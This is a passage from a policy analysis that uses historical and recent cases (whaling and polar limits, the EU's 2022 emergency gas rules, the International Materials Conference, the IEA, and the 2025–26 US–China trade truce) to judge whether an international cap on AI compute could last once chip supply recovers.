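All three limits continue if every government does nothing, but the number of governments needed to end them varies from one to nearly all:

| Limit | Who can end it for everyone | How one country can free itself |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Three-quarters of the members voting | Object in time, or leave on about six months' notice |
| Arctic fishing | Any one party, when a term ends (first in 2037) | Leave on six months' notice |
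| Antarctic mining | Until 2048, all consultative parties; after that, a large majority to adopt the change and every 1991 consultative party to ratify it | Leave on two years' notice, but only after an adopted change has stalled for three years |

The Arctic rule is closer to a fixed term than it looks. One government can end the limit by objecting, just as one government can end a treaty that lapses unless everyone renews it. The government has to object openly and by a deadline, though, so the limit can't lapse because ministers were busy or a parliament was slow. That may be enough while few governments care about the fish, but it would not stop a government determined to end the limit.

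A high threshold for ending a limit does little to preserve it if countries can leave easily. Opponents of the whaling ban never came near the three-quarters of votes needed to end it, but the countries that wanted to hunt did so anyway. The Antarctic rule is, on paper, the hardest of the three to escape because it has both a high threshold for ending it and narrow conditions for leaving.

Neither the Arctic limit nor the Antarctic one has yet been expensive to comply with. No fleet is waiting to fish at the North Pole, and the Antarctic parties had no working mines to close when they reaffirmed their "strong and unequivocal commitment" to the mining ban in 2016.

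## The European Union's emergency gas rules after the 2022 shortage

The limits on whaling, Arctic fishing and Antarctic mining stay in force unless governments act to end them. When Russia cut off most of its gas in 2022, the European Union (EU) mostly did the opposite and adopted emergency rules that would expire within a few years unless someone renewed them. Four of these rules came out of the same shortage and met different fates:

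| Rule | First term | Renewal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent cut in gas demand | August 2022 to March 2023 | To March 2024, then as a recommendation to March 2025 | Expired |
| Cap on the gas price | February 2023 to January 2024 | To January 2025 | Expired |
| Gas stores 90 percent full before winter | June 2022 to December 2025 | To December 2027, on looser terms | In force, but the Commission wants it to lapse |
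| Joint gas purchasing | One year from December 2022 | One more year, then a permanent law | Running |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws. The Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, adopts them, usually together with the European Parliament.

### A shortage that eased but didn't end

Russian pipelines delivered about 150 billion cubic metres of gas a year to the EU before the crisis and 25 billion in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Review on the functioning of Regulation (EU) 2022/1369* (2024). To make up the difference, the EU used about 65 billion cubic metres less and imported about 10 billion more through other pipelines and about 50 billion more by ship as liquefied natural gas (LNG).

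The benchmark gas price rose above €300 per megawatt-hour in August 2022 and was around €49 in mid-January 2025, Hart Energy reported. But supply had recovered only partly. In early 2024 the Commission still considered the world market tight and expected few new LNG plants before 2026. Europe therefore never had a gas glut comparable to the chip glut that new fabs might create.

### A limit on demand that nobody had to obey

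Of the four rules, the limit on gas demand is the closest to a compute cap, because it restricted how much of a scarce good each country used.

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation on coordinated demand-reduction measures for gas* (2022) set each country a voluntary target of using 15 percent less gas than its average over the previous five years. EUbusiness reported that ministers called the regulation an "exceptional and extraordinary measure" that would apply for one year. The target would have become mandatory if the Council had declared a "Union alert", which it never did. According to the Council, the Commission could propose an alert if voluntary savings were too small or if five countries that had declared national alerts asked for one.

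Between August 2022 and December 2023 the EU used 18 percent less gas than average, saving 101 billion cubic metres. A 15 percent cut would have saved about 84 billion, so Europeans could have used another 17 billion without exceeding the limit. Twenty-one countries cut their use by at least 15 percent, so an alert would have constrained at most the other six.

The Council renewed the regulation for a year in March 2023. Near the end of that year, the Commission proposed replacing it with a recommendation because the situation was more stable than it had been for two years, according to its announcement (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission recommends that Member States continue saving gas to secure supplies*). Ministers agreed in March 2024 (Baccini, 2024, *EU, not mandatory measures to reduce gas demand extended*). The recommendation kept the 15 percent figure, but the Council lost its power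 to make the cut mandatory.

Governments gave up that power even though it placed no burden on them at the time. They had justified it by the shortage, which was easing. A compute agreement justified by a chip shortage could lose support in the same way when chips became plentiful, even if AI had become more dangerous.

### Whether the rule or the price reduced demand

High prices give people a reason to save gas even without a regulation. The breakdown by sector in the European Commission's 2024 review doesn't separate the effect of the price from the effect of the regulation, though the Commission presents the savings as evidence that the voluntary measures worked.

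Some evidence suggests that high prices, rather than the regulation, reduced industry's gas use. Industry accounted for 47 percent of the saving, homes 43 percent and power stations 10 percent, according to an estimate from nine countries that use 80 percent of the EU's gas. Makers of chemicals and metals reduced their gas use early in the crisis, and output in energy-intensive industries fell. The Commission noted that industrial demand hadn't recovered, although the target left room for it to do so. Factories would probably have used that room if the regulation had been holding them back. The Commission also expected companies that could burn either gas or another fuel to return to gas as it became cheaper, which suggests that they had switched because of the price.

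Mild weather explains part of the saving in homes. Heating degree days, which measure how cold it was and for how long, were 7 percent below average in the winter of 2022/23, while gas demand fell by 19 percent. The regulation may have contributed indirectly to the rest by requiring governments to update their gas-saving plans. They ran information campaigns, limited heating in public buildings and subsidised heat pumps. Some also introduced rebates for customers who used less gas and higher tariffs for those who used much more. Power stations burned less gas in 2023 largely because French nuclear plants returned to service, hydropower reservoirs were fuller and new wind and solar farms opened.

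Demand also stayed low after the regulation expired. It averaged 17 percent below normal from August 2022 to January 2025, according to Commission figures reported by S&P Global. The saving up to the end of 2023 was 18 percent, which implies roughly 16 percent over the next 13 months, ten of which came after the regulation had ended. The recommendation was still in place, but it had no legal force. The price had also fallen by more than 80 percent from its peak, so the worst of the price shock can't explain the later savings either. Some of the change was presumably lasting, because closed factories rarely reopen and households with heat pumps rarely go back to gas boilers.

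The EU as a whole therefore used less gas than the limit allowed until the limit expired. A compute cap would probably be harder to maintain, because AI companies show no sign of wanting fewer chips.

### A price cap that never applied

The Council adopted the price cap in December 2022. It would take effect only if two conditions held for three working days, which the Council of the EU's *Regulation 2023/2920* (2023) restates:

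month-ahead price > €180 per megawatt-hour

month-ahead price − reference price for LNG > €35 per megawatt-hour

The month-ahead price is what traders on the main Dutch market pay for gas delivered the following month. The comparison with LNG was meant to limit the cap to spikes that world prices didn't explain. The market never met the conditions for the cap.

The gas price cap began on 1 February 2023 for one year, and the Council extended it once, according to *31 January 2025 marks the final day of the Market Correction Mechanism* (2025) from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators. Shortly before it ended, 37 members of the European Parliament from four political groups asked for an urgent extension (Agence Europe, *37 MEPs call on European Commission to consider extending wholesale gas price*, 2025). Several members also wanted a lower ceiling, because the price had passed €50 for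 the first time since 2023 (Agence Europe, *31 January marks end of market correction mechanism for capping gas prices*, 2025). The Commission refused to propose an extension, and the cap lapsed.

Members of Parliament could only make requests, because the Council had adopted the price cap and the demand limit under Article 122(1) of the EU's treaty, which lets it act in a supply emergency on a proposal from the Commission and without a vote in Parliament. The Commission could therefore let the cap expire by doing nothing, and either power could do the same with the five-year compute limit that Finke proposes.

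In other respects the price cap is a poor match for a compute cap. It would have constrained the market when gas was scarce but not once supply had recovered, so governments gained no immediate relief by letting it lapse.

### Storage targets and the new shortage of 2026

Gas companies normally buy gas in summer, store it underground and sell it at a higher price in winter. These stores provide about 30 percent of the gas that the EU uses in winter. In a crisis, summer gas can cost as much as winter gas, so companies can't profit from storing it. In June 2022 the EU therefore adopted a law that made governments responsible for filling their stores to 90 percent by 1 November, with binding intermediate targets during the year.

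Countries met the target comfortably at first. According to Pipeline Journal's *EU Proposes Extending Gas Storage Rules to 2027*, the EU's gas stores were 99 percent full on 1 November 2023, and by March 2025, when the Commission proposed extending the rules for two years, they had exceeded the target before every winter. Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen called it "crucial that we continue with this tool".

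Governments were willing to extend the target but wanted exemptions. The Commission told them that their version would in effect lower it to 67 percent, as a person familiar with the talks said in Energy Connects' *EU Nations Support More Leeway to Fill Gas Storage Before Winter*. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1733* (2025), kept the figure of 90 percent but loosened the terms around it:

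- A country can reach the target on any day between 1 October and 1 December and doesn't have to stay there.
- The intermediate targets no longer bind governments.
- A country can stop 10 percentage points short in difficult conditions, which include high prices.
- It can stop another 5 points short if it produces more gas than it uses, or if it has a very large store that fills slowly.
- The Commission can allow a further 5 points for one season if bad market conditions persist.

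A country that qualified for every deviation could stop filling its gas storage at 70 percent, and most others could stop at 75. A government that misses even the lower figure has to explain why, and the Commission can then issue a recommendation.

In March 2026 a war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry much of the Gulf's oil and LNG. Over the next 52 days the EU's fossil fuel imports cost about €75 billion, compared with €51 billion for the same volumes at pre-war prices, according to the European Commission's *AccelerateEU* (2026). The Commission encouraged governments to use the 10-point deviation and offered to consider allowing the further 5 points.

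Gaveas (2026), in *Στο 65% τα αποθέματα φυσικού αερίου της ΕΕ*, reported that the EU's gas stores were 65 percent full in early September, the lowest level in 15 years. On 1 November the EU's stores were about 75 percent full and Germany's were 61 percent full, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Kommission will weg von festen Füllzielen für Gasspeicher*. The German figure was below the lowest level the deviations allow.

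On 2 December the Commission proposed letting the target expire at the end of 2027 and relying more on each country's assessment of its own risks. Jørgensen, who had called the tool crucial 21 months earlier, said the EU was giving up a uniform rule imposed from above, but not gas storage itself. *EU rethinks mandatory gas storage as early cold exposes energy security gaps* (Oren, 2026) described a draft that would require countries to have enough gas to supply households through seven days of extreme cold, 30 days of high demand or a similar period without a major supplier. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the new rules, but the storage target will expire even if they can't agree.

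Better access to LNG may be a reason for dropping the target, along with the cost of filling the stores. LNG now makes up about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports, and Ben McWilliams of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, told reporters that better access to it could make mandatory storage unnecessary. But governments had asked for exemptions before the Hormuz crisis, partly because of high prices, and they missed the target when filling the stores became very expensive.

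Gas is most expensive to store during a shortage, whereas a compute cap would be most burdensome after supply recovers. Governments could still escape the burden in a similar way. No country left the EU over gas storage. Member states kept the 90 percent target, added exceptions, and then missed it without any serious penalty. The parties to a compute agreement might likewise ask for exemptions for medical research or national defence long before either gave notice of withdrawal.

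The price cap had ended 13 months before Hormuz closed, and the demand regulation almost two years before. In January the Commission had concluded that the emergency rules of 2022 had been necessary and that the EU needed stronger permanent ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes “fitness check” on EU laws* (2026). In April CAN Europe (2026), a network of climate campaign groups, asked for new rules building on the 15 percent cut. In its crisis plan that month, the Commission promised a catalogue of ways to save energy. By October one research institute had warned that the EU might need to cut winter gas demand by 7 percent, according to Euronews' *EU may need to cut winter gas demand by 7%* (2026).

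The EU can adopt an emergency gas rule within weeks, as it did in the summer of 2022. Two rival governments that let a compute limit lapse would probably need much longer to negotiate another, and by then they would have more chips to give up.

### Joint purchasing became permanent

In December 2022 the Council also created a temporary service that pooled companies' orders for gas and invited suppliers to bid for them. Companies had to submit some of their orders but didn't have to buy anything. The EU extended the service for a year, and a gas market law adopted in May 2024 made it permanent and voluntary.

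The service pooled orders for 90 billion cubic metres of gas between 2023 and 2025 and matched suppliers to 77 billion of that, according to the Commission. A match only introduces a buyer to a supplier, so companies may have bought much less. By 2026 the wider platform also covered raw materials, and the Commission planned to use it in its response to the Hormuz crisis.

Joint purchasing was easier to make permanent than the other rules because it didn't restrict companies, which could ignore it if they found it useless. It now continues unless Parliament and the Council repeal it, much as the whaling ban continues without a new vote. The EU's crisis powers over gas have shrunk but not disappeared, an example of the ratchet effect. In a compute agreement, a shared register of chips or a channel for reporting incidents might outlast the cap because it wouldn't restrict anyone either, as long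 as neither side saw it as a way for the other to spy.

### What the EU has that rival powers lack

The EU can overrule a reluctant government. In July 2025, Hungary voted against extending the gas storage target and Slovakia abstained, both because the text referred to a plan for phasing out Russian fuel, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers approve extension and revision of gas storage regulation* (2025). The law still applies to both countries, because the Council can usually adopt a law if 55 percent of governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population, vote for it. By contrast, neither the United States nor China could outvote the other on a compute limit.

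The Commission can also take a government to the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law, and the court can impose fines. Governments knew this when they wrote the gas rules, which may be one reason they kept the demand cut voluntary and gave themselves so many exemptions from the storage target. The United States and China have no common court, so they might accept stricter wording, but they would have less help enforcing it.

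The EU can use its common budget to compensate some of those who lose from a crisis. In 2026, for example, the Commission allowed governments to use an EU fisheries fund to cover fishing companies' higher costs. The parties to a compute agreement would have to set up a fund before they could compensate AI companies or fab owners in this way.

Saving gas also served each country's own interests. When Germany used less gas, it paid less for imports and left more for its neighbours, and no EU government had to fear that a neighbour would gain a lasting lead by burning more. In a compute agreement, each side would fear the other gaining such a lead, which would give both a reason to cheat even if chips were cheap and neither had any other use for more of them.

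## Why one shortage body closed in 1953 and another founded in 1974 is still running

The European Union handled its gas shortage with its existing parliament, court and budget. In two earlier shortages, governments had to create new organisations. In 1951 they founded the International Materials Conference (IMC) to share out metals and sulphur during the Korean War, and it closed in 1953. In 1974 oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) after an Arab oil embargo, and it survived the oil glut of the 1980s. The IEA's survival does not by itself show that limits on compute would last, because an organisation can carry on after its members have dropped the limits it was meant to run.

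### How the IMC shared out sulphur

A shortage of raw materials became acute after the Korean War broke out and worsened when Chinese troops joined the fighting, according to *International Materials Conference* (1951), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. Governments first tried "exporting as little, importing as much as possible". *The International Materials Conference in Retrospect* (Liebhafsky, 1957) treats this policy separately from the sharing that followed. In January 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed an international approach. By mid-February the United States had invited the main producing and consuming countries to join committees for particular materials, according to Hansard (1951), the record of the British Parliament.

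In April 1952, New Zealand's agriculture minister, K. J. Holyoake, explained the system to farmers in *The International Materials Conference* (Papers Past). A Central Group of eight countries and two regional organisations monitored supplies and set up committees where it saw a need. Seven committees covered materials from copper to wool, and 27 countries took part. Each committee made its own decisions, and the Central Group could not overrule them.

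The sulphur committee mattered to New Zealand because sulphur is used to make superphosphate fertiliser. The committee began by surveying world production and consumption, and sent every participating country a quarterly questionnaire. Some countries struggled with the forms, but the figures improved during 1951. Before it had good data, the committee made an interim allocation, which gave New Zealand 13,125 tons. It then set up a subcommittee to devise a formula, and before each quarterly allocation it invited all countries to argue their case in writing and in person.

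Late in 1951 the members reopened the formula and rejected several proposals. Delegates from the United States, Belgium, South Africa, Germany and Switzerland then drafted a new formula for the first half of 1952. Delegates from nine countries recommended it to their governments. Those from Britain, India and three other countries passed it on without a recommendation, and those from Australia and Sweden said they could not recommend it but would submit it anyway. Every government eventually accepted it, some with reservations.

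The committees of the International Materials Conference (IMC) could only make recommendations, so each needed a plan that every government preferred to a bidding war. The IMC had no sulphur or metal of its own to hand out, so governments carried out the allocations themselves. For metals, the plans covered defence, strategic stockpiles and essential civilian use, according to *International Materials conference* (1954). The IMC reported in March 1952 that members had mostly kept to the plans. The United States did so through price and material controls it already had under the Defense Production Act, a wartime economic law.

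An allocation was both a promise of supply and a limit on consumption. Small buyers gained from the promise. For example, JTA's *International Materials Conference Allocates Copper for Israel* (1952) reported that Israel received 100 metric tons of copper for the second quarter of 1952, equal to about 40 minutes of American supply. The United States could have outbid almost anyone, so the limit constrained its manufacturers from the start, unlike a slack compute cap, which would not constrain its parties at first.

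### Copper goes from shortage to surplus

Copper shows how quickly the reason for an allocation could disappear. In early 1953 American officials and legislators were still planning for a long shortage. The following figures, from Senate Finance Committee's *Copper Import Tax Suspension* (1953), cover the American market, not the IMC's allocations:

| Refined copper, short tons a month | 1952 | First half of 1953, forecast |
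|---|---|---|
| Demand | 174,000 | 174,000 |
| Total supply | 136,000 | 140,000 |
| Exports, and scrap that mills had refined for their own use | 18,000 | 13,000 |
| Left to meet demand | 118,000 | 127,000 |
| Shortfall | 56,000 | 47,000 |

A committee of the House of Representatives expected the shortage to last until at least June 1954. The Commerce Department wanted to suspend the import tax on copper for a year beyond that.

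By August 1953 Chile had about 70,000 tons of copper that it could not sell. In *Chile Requests United States Purchase 100,000 Tons of Copper for Stockpile*, Cabot (1953), the State Department official responsible for Latin America, attributed this partly to Chile's asking price of 36½ cents a pound, when the market price was 28½ to 30 cents. But Cabot also warned that selling the copper could weaken "an already unstable market". Six months earlier, the forecast had implied that American buyers alone would take that much extra copper in about six weeks.

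The forecast probably went wrong because of what it counted as demand. Most of the 174,000 tons were "stated requirements", the amounts users requested under rationing, and the rest included additions to the government's stockpile. Users who expect to receive less than they request have a reason to request more. The Commerce Department had also warned that a recession would upset its figures, and the fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953. AI companies' statements about how many chips they want deserve similar caution, particularly if negotiators use them to decide when a cap will start to bind.

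The IMC wound down one material at a time. Cotton never needed an allocation, because the 1951 harvest was good. A British minister reported in Hansard (1952) that by November 1952 the members had stopped allocating zinc and newsprint, which had become plentiful, and that the committees for wool, cotton and paper had closed in September. Members were still allocating copper, sulphur, nickel, cobalt, tungsten and molybdenum. The minister insisted that the IMC was "not in abeyance", and said the Central Group could recall any committee if a shortage returned.

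### Objections from producers and Congress

Producers had reason to dislike the IMC, because they can charge the most during a shortage. In April 1951 Australia rejected an American request to allocate wool and said it would give up its auctions only in a general war. American military buyers had just cut their estimate of the wool they needed by 15 percent, and Australian prices had fallen by 20 percent, so the pressure to share was already easing. The wool committee never agreed on a plan.

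Chile's quarrel was mainly with the United States, over a separate copper agreement the two countries had made in 1951. Miller, in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs*, described fierce criticism of the Chilean government for not getting a higher price. In 1952 Chile ended the agreement and took over the sale of its copper, according to the State Department's *Chile Denounces Copper Agreement*. Chile therefore left the deal to profit from scarcity, but about a year later it was holding unsold copper.

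American manufacturers objected because they had to go without metal so that foreign competitors could have some. In January 1952, during talks about sending steel to Britain, American officials feared that the public would blame the shipments for factory closures at home. According to State Department notes of the talks, the officials said that many of those factories could not have used the steel because they also lacked copper and aluminium, but that few people knew this.

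In July 1952 Congress barred the State Department from spending any of its budget on participating in the IMC. The ban is in section 113 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 495* (1952), directly after a section that denies money to organisations promoting "one world government". Nine days earlier, in a statement published by the Truman Library (1952), President Truman had said that the newly amended Defense Production Act would let the United States keep cooperating through the IMC. But Stricker (1956) wrote in *International Commodity Agreements* that the amendments restricted the IMC's power over the American economy. Both had an interest, since Truman was defending a law he had just signed and Stricker worked for General Motors, which needed a great deal of metal.

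The revolt in Congress came while copper was still very scarce, so recovery can't have caused it. It also didn't close the IMC at once. The ban covered only the State Department's money, which presumably left other departments free to take part, and members were still allocating six materials four months later. Zinc and newsprint show that an allocation ended when supply improved, regardless of Congress. Congress probably had more effect on what the IMC could become after the allocations. In its March 1952 report, the IMC had expected its committees to move gradually from emergency sharing to long-term studies of production and demand. Once its most important member could no longer fund it from the State Department's budget, it had little chance of becoming a permanent research body. Its last report covered the period to September 1953.

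### How the IEA got through the oil glut

The IEA faced a much longer test. Oil prices fell from around $35 a barrel in 1981 to less than $15 in the summer of 1986, and the fear of an oil shortage that had brought its members together largely disappeared.

The International Energy Agency's founding treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, made the agency difficult to close. Sixteen countries signed it in November 1974. Under Article 69, it was to run for ten years from its entry into force and then continue until a majority of the governing board voted to end it. The ten years expired in January 1986, just as oil prices were collapsing. A treaty that needed renewal would have come up for a decision when it seemed least necessary, but this one continued without any action by its members. Any country could leave on 12 months' notice, and none did so during the glut.

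The agency also had a permanent secretariat in Paris, within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Members funded it through regular contributions. Its staff collected oil statistics, reviewed each member's energy policy and published forecasts. Governments and traders could use this work whether oil was scarce or plentiful. The political scientist Robert Keohane, who used the agency as a case in *After Hegemony* (1984), argued that governments keep imperfect institutions partly because new ones are hard to create.

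The treaty's main ongoing duty became easier to meet as supply recovered, whereas a cap on chips would become harder to meet. Members that import oil have to hold reserves, originally equal to 60 days of net imports and later to 90. Suppose a country imports 2 million barrels a day and holds the required 180 million. If high prices lead it to use less oil and its imports fall to 1.5 million barrels a day, it needs only 135 million in reserve, leaving 45 million to spare. Cheap oil may later push its imports up again, but the extra barrels it then has to store are also cheap.

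The agency also took on new work, extending its studies from oil to gas, electricity, renewable energy and the minerals used in batteries. France, which had refused to join in 1974, became a member in 1992, when oil was cheap. Membership has since passed 30, and China and India have joined as associates, which do not have to hold reserves as full members do.

New tasks can also put a body's support at risk. In July 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, threatened to withdraw the United States from the IEA unless it changed, mainly because of its forecasts that demand for oil would soon peak. The IMC lost American support over its recommendations to send metal elsewhere, whereas the IEA risked losing it over research unrelated to sharing oil.

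### Differences between the two bodies

| | International Materials Conference | International Energy Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Committees that governments joined by invitation, with power only to recommend | Treaty that continues until a majority ends it |
| Budget | Depended on governments' willingness to keep paying for a temporary body | Regular contributions from members |
| Staff | An executive secretary, with government delegates making the decisions | Permanent secretariat |
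| Use in normal times | Surveys and a few long-term studies | Statistics, forecasts and policy reviews |
| Who bore the cost of its rules | Manufacturers who went without materials, and producers who could have charged more | Taxpayers and fuel buyers, who paid for reserves |

The last row may explain the difference as much as the legal form does. The cost of oil reserves is spread over millions of people, few of whom know they are paying it. The IMC's allocations hurt a small number of large companies that knew exactly what they had lost and could complain to Congress. A compute cap would fall on an even smaller group of AI companies and fab owners, so it would face opposition more like the IMC's, even if a treaty set the cap.

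A treaty would still have helped the IMC, but not necessarily its allocations, because nobody had a reason to share out zinc once anyone could buy it. The IMC's closure is weak evidence that a compute agreement would end the same way, because an agreement meant to slow dangerous AI development would still have a purpose after chip supply recovered, unlike one meant only to divide scarce chips fairly.

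### The agency survived but its import limits didn't

The IEA's founders wanted members to restrain demand, draw on reserves and share oil together if supplies fell by 7 percent. Members have never activated this full system. During the Iranian revolution of 1979, the overall shortfall stayed below 7 percent, yet prices more than doubled. Members promised that spring to cut their demand by about 5 percent, but the promise came too late and was too loose to stop the panic.

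The agency's members also tried a standing limit, the closest parallel to a compute cap. In 1977 they set a goal of holding their combined oil imports to 26 million barrels a day in 1985, and after the 1979 crisis they added ceilings for individual countries. By 1985 high prices, weak economies and new oil from Alaska and the North Sea had brought imports far below 26 million. Members didn't replace the limit with a tighter one, so there was no ceiling in place when cheap oil led imports to rise again.

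The IEA therefore shows that a shortage body can survive the recovery of supply, along with a duty to hold reserves, which recovery makes cheaper to meet, but not that a limit on consumption can. Governments kept the statistics, staff and reserves, and dropped the import ceilings before they could force painful cuts. Similarly, a chip registry could outlast a compute cap.

Keeping the agency running made it easier to respond to later shortages. In January 1991 members began releasing reserves within hours of the first air strikes of the Gulf War, under a plan they had agreed the week before, and they released reserves together four more times between 2005 and 2022. But releasing reserves gives people more of the oil they want instead of limiting how much they use. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the agency also published a ten-point plan for using less oil, including lower speed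 limits and car-free Sundays in cities. The plan was only advice, and members did not adopt a common limit.

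## The United States–China truce on rare earths and export controls

The countries that ran the IMC and the IEA were mostly on friendly terms, but the United States and China are rivals. Since November 2025 they have kept a truce over goods that each needs from the other. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, and their governments have since extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027.

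### What each side suspended

The dispute escalated within two weeks in autumn 2025. The United States keeps lists of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. On 29 September it extended those controls to companies at least 50 percent owned by a listed firm, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025). A subsidiary that had been free to buy chipmaking software now needed the same licence as its parent.

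On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets for motors, missiles and disk drives. It had already restricted some of them in April. The new rules also covered certain industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). A foreign manufacturer would have needed a Chinese licence to export some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. China would have decided case by case on licences for materials used to make advanced chips.

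In Busan each side agreed to hold back its new measures, along with some older ones:

| Measure | Side | First end date | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Extra 24 percent tariff on American goods | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
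| Export controls on affiliates of listed companies | United States | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Port fees on each other's ships | Both | 10 November 2026 | 9 January (US), 10 January (China) |

China also promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 through 2028, and to restrict exports of chemicals used to make fentanyl. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points. These terms come from a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). China's commerce ministry issued only a general statement, and many details were still open, according to another law firm, Baker McKenzie.

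China suspended the October rules on rare earths and agreed to issue general licences under the older ones, but it kept the legal power to refuse them. The fact sheet overstates the deal when it describes it as one that would "effectively eliminate" China's controls. For example, Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that sixteen American organisations on China's export control list can receive sensitive goods during the truce, but their suppliers must still apply to the ministry for a licence. China could therefore slow deliveries without formally ending the truce.

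The United States kept its controls on advanced AI chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in September 2026 that the talks had not covered the small number of high-end American chips that need a licence (Reuters, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer*, 2026).

### Substitutes for magnets and chips

The bargain works because neither side can quickly replace what the other sells. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2024 China refined about 91 percent of the world's magnet rare earths and made about 94 percent of its rare-earth magnets. American companies design the best AI chips and sell software and machines that Chinese fabs still need.

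Both governments are paying to end this dependence. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine. MP planned to open a second magnet factory in 2028 and raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, about a sixth of the 58,000 tonnes of magnets that China exported in 2024. Magnets that work at high temperatures also need heavy rare earths such as dysprosium. No company outside China produced separated dysprosium commercially until the Australian company Lynas did so in May 2025. American dependence should therefore shrink from 2028 but is unlikely to disappear then.

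Estimates of Chinese chip output vary. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly twice its output in 2025. Kessler was defending the controls, so he had a reason to give a low figure, and Bloomberg's figure for 2026 was a plan, not a count of finished chips. Huawei has also announced new Ascend models for late 2027 and late 2028. Even 600,000 chips would not make China independent, because each is weaker than Nvidia's best and Chinese companies have trouble getting enough high-bandwidth memory.

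As substitutes arrive, each side has less to lose from the end of the truce, even if neither has broken its promises. Suppose a country needs 100 tonnes of magnets a month and makes 10 itself (the numbers are invented). If its rival cut off supplies, it would be 90 tonnes short each month. Once it makes 60, the same cut-off would leave it only 40 short, and the same stockpile would last more than twice as long.

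The United States and China are unlikely to reduce their dependence on each other at the same pace. If American magnet factories open on time while China is still short of chips, Washington would lose less than Beijing by ending the truce. China might then prefer to use its control over rare earths before 2028, while the threat is still effective. The United States likewise has a motive to use its advantage in chips before Huawei catches up. Mutual dependence can therefore sustain a deal for some years, but it also gives each side a reason to act while the other is still dependent.

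Nobody yet knows how the truce would fare once the two sides no longer depend on each other. Its only renewal came while they still did, so that renewal is comparable to renewing a compute agreement during a chip shortage, not after supply recovers.

### How the two governments bought two months

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiated the extension with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. They met at length in New York on 20 September and in Washington on 23 September, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *习近平抵达华盛顿之际，美方宣布贸易休战协议延长至明年1月* (2026). Between the two meetings, the Financial Times reported that the countries had failed to agree on an extension, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. Bessent announced the extension on the evening Xi arrived for a state visit.

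The two-month extension was meant to allow time for a larger deal. Bessent said the negotiators had met to see whether they could do "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He didn't promise to finish that deal by January and said Washington was open to continuing the existing arrangement. After the summit, the two sides proposed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods each. They had not completed that plan when China extended its side of the truce on 9 November, a day before it expired, according to Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026).

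Each government had to renew its own measures. China issued notices on tariffs, port fees, minerals, 11 companies on its "unreliable entity" list and five American-linked units of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the rule on affiliates, and the trade representative's office extended 178 tariff exemptions. The process took 47 days from Bessent's announcement, and the extension lasts 61 days.

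### Disputes over compliance

Each side has accused the other of falling short, but neither has used that as a reason to leave the truce. Bessent said in September that China was keeping its promise on soybeans but buying less of other American farm products than it had pledged. China complained about new American restrictions on technology, investment and biotechnology. Ma's account, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, doesn't mention the shortfall in farm purchases.

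American courts have also complicated the bargain by striking down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The administration has said it will replace them under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices. When China extended its own tariff suspension, it warned that it would adjust its countermeasures depending on what Washington did. A court can remove a measure that a president has offered to suspend. A court could also strike down a compute limit that rested on a doubtful domestic power, and the other side would have to decide whether that counted as a breach.

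The most serious dispute is over chips. On 16 November, the United States published a rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. It took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as closing a way round the existing ban on shipping such chips to China. A data centre that provides "significant" computing capacity to a company with its headquarters in China now needs a licence for the advanced chips it uses. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

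China's foreign ministry said the rule ran counter to the two sides' "common understandings", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to the Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The United States could answer that chips were never part of the deal, and its published terms support that reading, but China objects to the rule's purpose. A truce that pauses one set of controls is worth less to China if the United States can tighten another set while it is in force.

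The truce survived this episode. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, China extended its suspension of the near-ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January (Wang, 2026, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*). The new date is probably just the original one plus two months, but it still gives China 17 days after the main deadline to see what the United States has done before deciding on these materials.

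### What Shenzhen left open

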